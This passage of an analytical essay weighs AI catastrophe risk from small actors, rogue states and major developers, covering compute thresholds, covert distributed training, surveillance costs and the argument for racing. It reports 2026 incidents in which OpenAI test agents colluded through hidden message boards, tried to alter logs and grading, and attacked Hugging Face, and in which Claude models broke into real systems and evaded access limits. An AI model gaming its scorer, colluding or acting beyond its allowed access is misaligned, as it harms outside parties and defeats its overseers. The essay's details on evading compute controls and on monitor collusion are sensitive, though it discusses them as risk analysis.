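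16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The group would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume the chips are 50 per cent busy and use a less precise number format that doubles their speed. Either period is long enough to put most people off. The chips would age and some would break, and the group would have to keep its secret throughout.

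Suppose a dangerous system needs a hundred times less computation, or 10²² FLOP. The same 16 chips would finish in 18 days. The group would not need permission for the training run or have to register its chips, so the only rule it might break is one about what kind of research people may do.

Ordinary progress could bring about such a hundredfold reduction. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, the reduction would take 4.2 years. It would take 2.6 years at Epoch AI's sixfold rate and about seven at the 1.9-fold rate from the experiments with small public models. A brain-like method could also achieve it in one step. Byrnes's guess for such a method is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 chips about five weeks.

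Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. Their treaty would ban work on making training much more efficient and restrict research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. They expect governments to notice large research efforts but concede that a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Restricting such a group's access to chips wouldn't help much. A member of MIRI's team cites early research that found developers had tested about two-thirds of recent improvements to AI algorithms on less hardware than 16 H100s.

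The treaty also does little about models that already exist. GLM-5.3 runs on a server with eight data-centre chips, half the number that would require registration. Further training of such a model stays legal up to 10²³ FLOP, which would take 16 chips six months. That is more than enough to remove its safeguards or teach it a narrow skill. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their plan depends on halting development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. If a developer publishes such a model first, governments would have to monitor how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive.

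### Training spread over many small sites

A well-funded developer might try to get around the limit on clusters by dividing its hardware among many sites, each too small to need registering. Companies normally keep chips together because the chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. But researchers have found ways to train with much slower connections, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks how far these methods would weaken the proposed rules.

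Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator from published experiments. It estimates the cheapest way to reach a given amount of computation within about two years, using only sites below the treaty's limit. Splitting the hardware across sites wastes some of the work and often forces the developer to train a smaller model than it wants. The last column of the table therefore gives the size of a normal training run that would produce an equally good model.

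| Computation reached | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent normal training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | just over 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first row exceeds the draft treaty's limit. The second exceeds the level at which the European Union's AI Act requires safety tests, and the third exceeds the threshold in California's law on frontier models. A rich sect or a start-up could afford the first, and probably the second, but the third takes the resources of a state or a major developer.

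The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest training run that makes sense. If hardware, software and budgets are all improving, a developer who starts later with better tools eventually overtakes one who started earlier. The longest worthwhile run is

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At current rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow all three, which stretches it to two years. Shorter runs would need more sites for the same result, but he finds that even six months is enough to pass the thresholds.

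The estimates for bigger runs are less certain. The largest real example of this kind of training, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the treaty's limit. Rahman took the most important efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training at once, and he extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data. He considers the basic finding solid but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

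A small actor also probably wouldn't bother to break the limit. For $1.6 million, it would get a model weaker than many it could download for free. Breaking the limit makes sense for someone who wants to surpass every public model, which takes much more money, or who has a new algorithm that gets far more out of 10²⁴ operations.

Rahman rates each countermeasure separately against states and against everyone else.

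| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry that checks locations | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Limit on a cluster's memory as well as its speed | medium | medium | low |
| Inspections at short notice | medium | medium | low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |
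| Slowing down internet connections | high | low | extreme |

He recommends the first four and concludes that, together with ordinary intelligence work, they would make hidden training detectable again. The registry would take years to become effective, though, because most chips now in use can't report their location. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, and Rahman wants a similar programme for secret training runs.

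MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which appeared a month before Rahman's paper, summarises the same research but is more confident, calling it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Since it describes the same project, it isn't an independent second opinion. It argues that the network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that at least one of the technicians who visit them would report it. But Rahman's paper gives 34 sites for 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer than 5,000 for 10²⁶. The limit on memory would multiply the number of sites by about five, to only about 170 for the smaller run.

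The number of people involved makes a big difference. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent for five people, about 50 per cent for 70, and practically certain for 1,000. The same formula makes a catastrophe more likely as the number of dangerous actors grows, but here it helps the authorities. It suggests that MIRI is right about a network with thousands of sites but too confident about one with 34, which a small and loyal team could look after. It also explains why whistleblower programmes do so badly against states, since a North Korean engineer whose family lives in Pyongyang is much less than 1 per cent likely to call a foreign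 hotline.

### A hidden project run by a great power

The largest covert projects would belong to governments that had promised not to run them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, analysed this case for *AI 2040*, its 2026 scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A supplement to the scenario considers what would happen if a government hid some of its chips when the agreement began. It assumes about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Half of the world's chips would be doing AI research, so legal research would have about 200 times as much computing power as the hidden project. The supplement predicts that the hidden project would progress very slowly, because it treats computing power as one of the main drivers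 of progress.

Half a million hidden chips is a plausible number, well within the estimated range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Running them would also take about 650 megawatts of power. Critics of the scenario worry more about algorithms. The plan makes research very transparent so that countries can check on each other, but this could also give a secret project every new discovery. One of the scenario's authors concedes that it matters how much leaks. The plan has legal developers improve their models mainly by adding chips rather than through better algorithms, partly because a spy can copy an algorithm but not a hundred million chips.

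A rough calculation shows how much leaks could matter. Suppose the hidden project gets every new algorithm immediately, and that algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold a year. With 200 times less computing power, it would reach each capability

ln(200) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.8 years

after legal developers could have reached it. At a sixfold rate the delay would be about three years. So leaked algorithms wouldn't let the hidden project overtake legal developers who kept moving. But if the agreement held those developers at a fixed level while algorithms went on improving, the hidden project would reach that level a few years later and then pass it.

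A rogue state would be further behind. With 25,000 chips instead of 500,000, North Korea would need another 2.7 years at the threefold rate. It would also depend much more on leaks, since it has fewer researchers of its own.

People who have discussed the scenario also disagree about whether anyone would find the project. The author who answered the critics thinks discovery is very likely, and almost certain by 2040 because of better technology such as reliable lie detectors. One commenter put the chance that spies would uncover it at over 70 per cent if governments also dismantled the factories that make advanced chips. He added that most of the hidden chips would probably break within about five years. Another replied that each government would still gain power by cheating, however much it feared AI. All these estimates are guesses, and a 30 per cent chance of missing a project that could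 end in human extinction would be very high.

### The price of watching everyone

Catching every small actor would take far more surveillance than any of these plans propose. A government that wanted to know about every dangerous use of eight chips would have to inspect the servers of universities, hospitals and small companies. If a gaming card were enough to do something dangerous, the government would also have to inspect the computers in people's homes.

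Bostrom has described what complete prevention might look like. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for signs that somebody is building a forbidden weapon. He doesn't recommend creating it now, but uses it to show what a society might have to consider if one person could destroy that society. Such a system would give enormous power to whoever ran it, and a dictator could use it to find dissidents as easily as terrorists.

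Milder measures raise the same problem. To enforce a ban on research, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing AI researchers, tracking the location of some of them, and placing auditors in their organisations. They estimate that the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, which seems manageable, but that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban on discussing certain algorithms would affect many of them. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the lie detectors that *AI 2040* relies on, because governments could so easily abuse them.

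Supporters of limited controls reply that the controls are worth having even if they don't catch everyone. Large projects will probably be the first to develop new dangerous capabilities, and governments can monitor those projects without entering anyone's home. Baker and colleagues suggest that leaving small users alone could even be an advantage, because it limits government overreach. The delay before smaller projects catch up also gives the rest of the world time to prepare its defences, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

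But the time runs out. Scher and colleagues themselves write that any "non-draconian" system of checks could survive only a few years if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, because ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on clusters, but this buys surprisingly little. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, halving the limit from 16 chips to eight gains

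ln(2) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.63 years,

or less than eight months. Each further halving gains the same eight months and brings in more people who have done nothing wrong. After four halvings the limit is a single chip, and the whole effort has bought two and a half years.

Slowing research would gain much more time. Rahman assumes that under a treaty, software would improve by only 50 per cent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction in the computation needed would take over 11 years instead of four, and each halving of the limit would gain 1.7 years. A government that wants a long delay without searching people's homes would therefore have to restrict what scientists may study and publish. Those restrictions would also be a serious loss of freedom, and they would do nothing about a dangerous model whose weights were already public.

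## How the risk compares with that from major developers

Even perfect surveillance of small actors would miss the organisations that build the most capable AI. Major developers reach most new capabilities first and run far more AI agents than anyone else, so they have many opportunities to cause a catastrophe. But unlike a group with one rented server, they have safety teams, outside evaluators and journalists watching them.

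### How the actors differ

| | Major developer | Rogue state | Small actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it gets a new capability | usually first | months later by download, years later by its own training | months later by download, many years later by its own training |
| Its best system | the strongest models, including unreleased ones | open-weight models, perhaps a stolen one | open-weight models |
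| Care | safety staff and monitoring, but pressure from rivals | unknown, and engineers may be afraid to object | anything from good to none |
| Visibility | outside evaluators, courts and the press | foreign intelligence services | usually none |
| Aims | profit, prestige, national power | survival, money, military advantage | anything from profit to mass murder |
| Chances for failure | few organisations with huge numbers of agents | few states with limited hardware | thousands of groups with a few agents each |

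Small actors look more dangerous in a count of actors than in a count of AI agents. Ten thousand small groups running five agents each would have 50,000 in total, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands in a single experiment in July 2026. But the small groups' agents would work under 10,000 different sets of precautions, the worst of which would be very bad.

Major developers spend substantial sums on precautions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that filters against requests about biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of the company's models. He worries that competitors, which are not required to keep such filters, could drop them to save money. A small actor doesn't have to compete on price, but it can remove a downloaded model's safeguards whenever they block what it wants to do.

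The law also treats the two differently. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, but both exempt companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei supports the exemption because small companies are unlikely to produce frontier models. That makes sense if the danger comes from training a model, but a small company could run someone else's dangerous model without having to report anything under either law.

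Nobody who runs a large AI company would gain from a catastrophe, so deliberate mass murder is much more likely to come from a small actor. But accidents can happen without a motive, and several happened at major developers in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

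OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw was not exploitable, and the agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

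All the agents installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. They found they could leave messages by creating folders in the store's temporary files. On the evening of 8 July one agent set up what became the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

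The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer. They didn't submit it, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check. One agent organised the search for a way round the expected check and, while active, gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Others tried to replace the target program with an easier one, alter their own logs or interfere with the grading. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

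On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this work. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified passages, all on a small scale.

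OpenAI's agents clearly pursued goals their operators didn't intend. A full loss of control would also require that OpenAI couldn't stop them, and METR's account gives no sign of that. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and by the end of the next day the board was much quieter. The agents' goal was minor, a pass mark in a test, but it led them to attack another company, and together they got further than any of them could have alone.

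METR's investigators had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They didn't examine earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing else important was removed without a note in the text.

A small actor could afford an experiment of this size. Suppose one server with eight chips can run 50 agents at once. Then 1,200 agents need 24 servers, or 192 chips, and at $2 an hour for each chip, five days would cost

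192 × $2 × 120 ≈ $46,000.

The small actor's model would probably be weaker than OpenAI's unreleased one. But given the usual lag, an open-weight model that matches GPT-5.6 Sol should arrive soon, if it hasn't already. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times, but a small, unidentified group would be hard to sue.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

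Anthropic found less dramatic incidents in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

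Anthropic considers these actions misaligned but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done.

Something similar happened when the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

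On 9 October Anthropic published a wider list of cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and rates these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

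In one such case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

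The problem isn't confined to two companies. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### What happens when nobody is looking

Anthropic found its four break-ins only because it went looking. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, turned up three. The company found the fourth, from January, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four and nothing else as serious.

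A small actor may not keep transcripts, let alone search them. The four founders with the money-making system would probably hear about a break-in only if the victim traced it back to them. So the lack of similar reports from small actors is very weak evidence that their systems behave better, and Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions suggests that they don't.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that monitors the company's test environments as they run. If a model tries aggressively to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A careful small actor could do something similar by having a second copy of its model check the first. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a reason to think this could work. In *It's 2030 and we fucked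 up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that today's models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may carry out a task in the wrong way but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, a model assigned to monitor another has no reason to conspire with it.

Barak wrote this in July, before METR published its findings, and the Hugging Face attack both supports and weakens his case. The agents' goal stayed close to their tasks, as he would expect. But hundreds of agents with different tasks still worked together against the rules, because they were all trying to get past the same scorer. A monitor would need a job that gave it nothing to gain from helping the models it watched.

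He also warns that failures have more opportunities to go unnoticed in closed environments than in a product with millions of users. He has secret government and company projects in mind, but the same applies to a server in somebody's office.

Monitoring also deters misuse. In one of Barak's examples, a North Korean intelligence officer is thinking of using an American model for something illicit. He risks nothing by trying if the model can only refuse, but if the company might detect the plan, he could lose the whole operation and probably his life. He wouldn't have that fear with a downloaded model, which the company can't monitor.

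### Using AI to seize power

A major developer or a government could also deliberately cause a lasting catastrophe by using AI to take and keep power. Amodei thinks people should worry about this "likely substantially more" than about destruction by individuals and small groups.

Today's dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, some of whom will refuse to do terrible things. AI could do the work of all these people. Amodei imagines millions of armed drones controlled by one AI system, surveillance that reads everyone's messages and lists the government's critics, personalised propaganda, and an AI strategist to plan the repression. Barak describes a less violent version, in which AI tax inspectors target a government's opponents and never leak, resign or report wrongdoing.

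Amodei ranks the actors that concern him by severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that listing AI companies is awkward for him as the head of one. He also has a commercial interest in how governments treat his Chinese rivals, but his reasons for the ranking don't depend on it.

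Small actors don't appear on his list, which makes sense because a hacker who steals a model doesn't also get an army, a police force or hundreds of millions of users. A few people at the top of a company or government might manage a takeover, but they would be using a major developer's resources.

A rogue state could use AI to tighten its control over its own people, and even a model some way behind the frontier might be good enough to read their messages. Dominating other countries would take far more computing power than such a state has. Amodei describes how a government could get more by seizing data centres that foreign companies have built on its territory. It could then run advanced AI there, although this wouldn't enable it to develop better models.

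This danger complicates the response to small actors, because many measures that keep AI away from terrorists also concentrate it in fewer hands. Barak worries about rules that would reserve the best models for a few. He wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models to keep watch on governments and companies. Amodei also fears that an overreaction to AI terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. But releasing every model's weights to stop governments from monopolising them would also give the models to everyone who wants to misuse them. Access through a company that monitors for serious misuse is a compromise, but it gives that company a great deal of power.

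### Why it matters who gets there first

Small actors mostly inherit what major developers build, so the dangers come in an order. Let q be the chance that the first developer to reach a dangerous capability causes a catastrophe with it, by losing control or by seizing power. If that doesn't happen, others get the capability later. Let r be the chance that one of them then causes a catastrophe, despite whatever defences exist by that time. The total chance is

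q + (1 − q) × r.

With invented values of 5 per cent for q and 10 per cent for r, the total is 14.5 per cent, and about two-thirds of it comes from the later actors. Without good defences, r might be 50 per cent, which would raise the total to 52.5 per cent. So the fact that major developers get the capability first doesn't settle which group is more dangerous.

If an AI system could cause a catastrophe as soon as it exists, perhaps during internal tests before outsiders know about it, the first developer to build one is a greater danger than lone hackers or rogue states.

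Suppose instead that the first developer's system is safe. It can protect the world from later and weaker ones if several conditions hold:

- Its owners can trust it and don't use it to take power.
- They use it to protect other people's computers and health systems too, not only their own.
- Defenders stay ahead as attackers improve.
- A better system can in fact block the attack.

Barak offers an argument for the last two. In a two-player contest, a much more intelligent player can predict the other's strategy and use moves the other doesn't know exist. If intelligence grows with computing power, and well-meaning actors have far more computing power and use it wisely, they should be able to win many contests that currently favour attackers.

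He is fairly confident that AI can improve defenses against hacking. Companies leave flaws in software partly because their programmers are busy adding features that customers will pay for. TeX, a typesetting program, is nearly free of flaws because its author stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected mistakes since. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can have both new features and secure code, and a small hospital can have AI security staff working day and night. He accepts that attackers may benefit sooner because they may adopt new tools faster.

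He is less sure about biological attacks, and Amodei is pessimistic. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach enormous numbers of people quickly. Even if an AI could design a vaccine in a day, that would be of limited use if factories needed months to produce it. Governments could make attacks harder to launch, but many simple precautions are missing. In an MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

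A small actor with a new method is the worst case for defenders, because they would be preparing for the models they know. Suppose a group with 100 chips finds a method that uses its chips m times more efficiently than anyone else's. If defenders have a million chips, the group is ahead only when

m > 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000.

If m is 1,000, roughly Byrnes's guess for a brain-like method, the defenders would still have ten times as much effective computing power. But if he is also right that language models can never become superintelligent, that advantage doesn't matter, because extra chips wouldn't make the defenders' models superintelligent.

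The defenders could copy the new method once they understood it, and would then be far ahead. But they would have to discover it in time, and the group might keep it secret. Until then, the defenders would have to rely on precautions that work against many kinds of attack, such as offline backups, stocks of protective equipment and manual controls for power stations.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

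Amodei thinks AI could kill millions of people, and he runs a company that builds it. He argues that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way of persuading them not to. The argument for going ahead can be set out in five premises:

1. If we stop, somebody else will build it.
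2. They will do so soon enough that stopping gains little time.
3. They will be more careless or more malicious than we are.
4. If we build it first, our system will protect the world from theirs.
5. Our work doesn't add more danger than it removes.

People use the same argument against a pause, with "we" meaning every developer who would obey it.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky predicted that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to do the same. He argued that weaker and weaker actors would eventually gain this ability, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

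But he didn't conclude that anyone should race. Let f be the chance that somebody else builds the system if we stop, and w the chance that they then cause a catastrophe. Building it first lowers the risk only if

q + (1 − q) × r < f × w.

If the left side is the earlier total of 14.5 per cent and w is 20 per cent, f has to be above 72.5 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks f is close to 100 per cent, but he also thinks that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will almost certainly lose control of it. If q is 95 per cent, going first can't help unless the others are more than 95 per cent likely to fail. The institute he co-founded therefore wants the worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues drafted.

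If one major developer stopped, a rival with its own chips and researchers would probably continue, but a lone hacker wouldn't get far without others' work. Yudkowsky's two years start when the leader succeeds, and followers have stayed close behind in recent years partly because they can read the leaders' papers, learn from their models' answers and download published weights. Much of this help would stop if the leaders stopped. If only hardware improved, a capability that costs $100 million would take about 20 years to fall to $100,000, instead of three to seven.

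A pause could therefore slow small actors a great deal, provided it covered research on algorithms as well as large training runs. It would do much less to slow a group with its own new method, because that group wouldn't need the leaders' help.

Racing between major developers increases the risk from small actors. If competition brings a dangerous capability forward by a year, open-weight models will probably bring it to small actors about a year earlier too, leaving hospitals, water companies and DNA suppliers a year less to prepare. A company in a hurry is also likely to spend less time protecting its weights from theft.

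Developers can too easily claim that others would be worse. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong, yet all four have the same reason to hurry. Hurrying can also destroy the advantage meant to justify it. If it raises q from 5 to 10 per cent, the left side of the formula rises from 14.5 to 19 per cent, and f must then be above 95 per cent. The existence of a reckless developer may give a careful one a reason to go ahead, but not a reason to take less care.

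Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, praises much of Amodei's essay but criticises him for endorsing the race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei does want to slow down a little. He thinks that denying China chips and the machines to make them would hold it back for a few years, which democracies could use to build AI more carefully. This plan undercuts the claim that stopping gains little time, because if export controls can delay the main rival by several years, the leaders can slow down by nearly as much without losing their lead. Amodei would answer that governments haven't adopted strong enough controls, so the leaders don't yet have those years.

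Barak takes an intermediate position on a pause. He thinks the best reason for one is that safety research could catch up. He is less convinced that society would use the time to prepare, since governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. He still wants researchers to work on ways to verify a pause, so that governments have the option.

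Companies have already shown that they can slow AI development without stopping it. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and releases, delayed others, and signed a joint letter about pacing development, though neither company is stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Published rankings and probabilities

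Few authors compare the threats directly, and fewer still divide them by actor. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future, in the next hundred years. He put it at one in ten from AI with the wrong goals and one in thirty from an engineered pandemic. By these estimates, loss of control seems the larger danger, but they don't separate small actors from large ones. A small group could lose control of an AI, and a government laboratory could release an engineered virus. The survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier doesn't make that distinction either.

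Amodei ranks the risk of a seizure of power above that of destruction by individuals, without giving probabilities. He would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as it becomes easy. But he sees a serious risk that, over a few years, someone among millions of people will carry out a major attack that could kill millions.

Barak also gives no numbers. He considers catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states. He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, none of these will be the sole cause. He expects many smaller failures to add up to a "hot mess" instead, much as the European powers stumbled into the First World War. Overall, he thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

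Both men work for major developers, which have an interest in arguments for continuing to build AI. Even so, both think governments and large companies could do at least as much damage as lone hackers.

The two kinds of danger are hard to separate in Barak's example of a hot mess, where a small actor sets off the crisis but the great powers would do most of the killing. People blame AI for job losses, and the public turns against it. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and restricts every new model to AI companies' own research and to national security. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, until one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Stopping the terrorists would prevent this disaster, and a calmer response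 to their attack might too.
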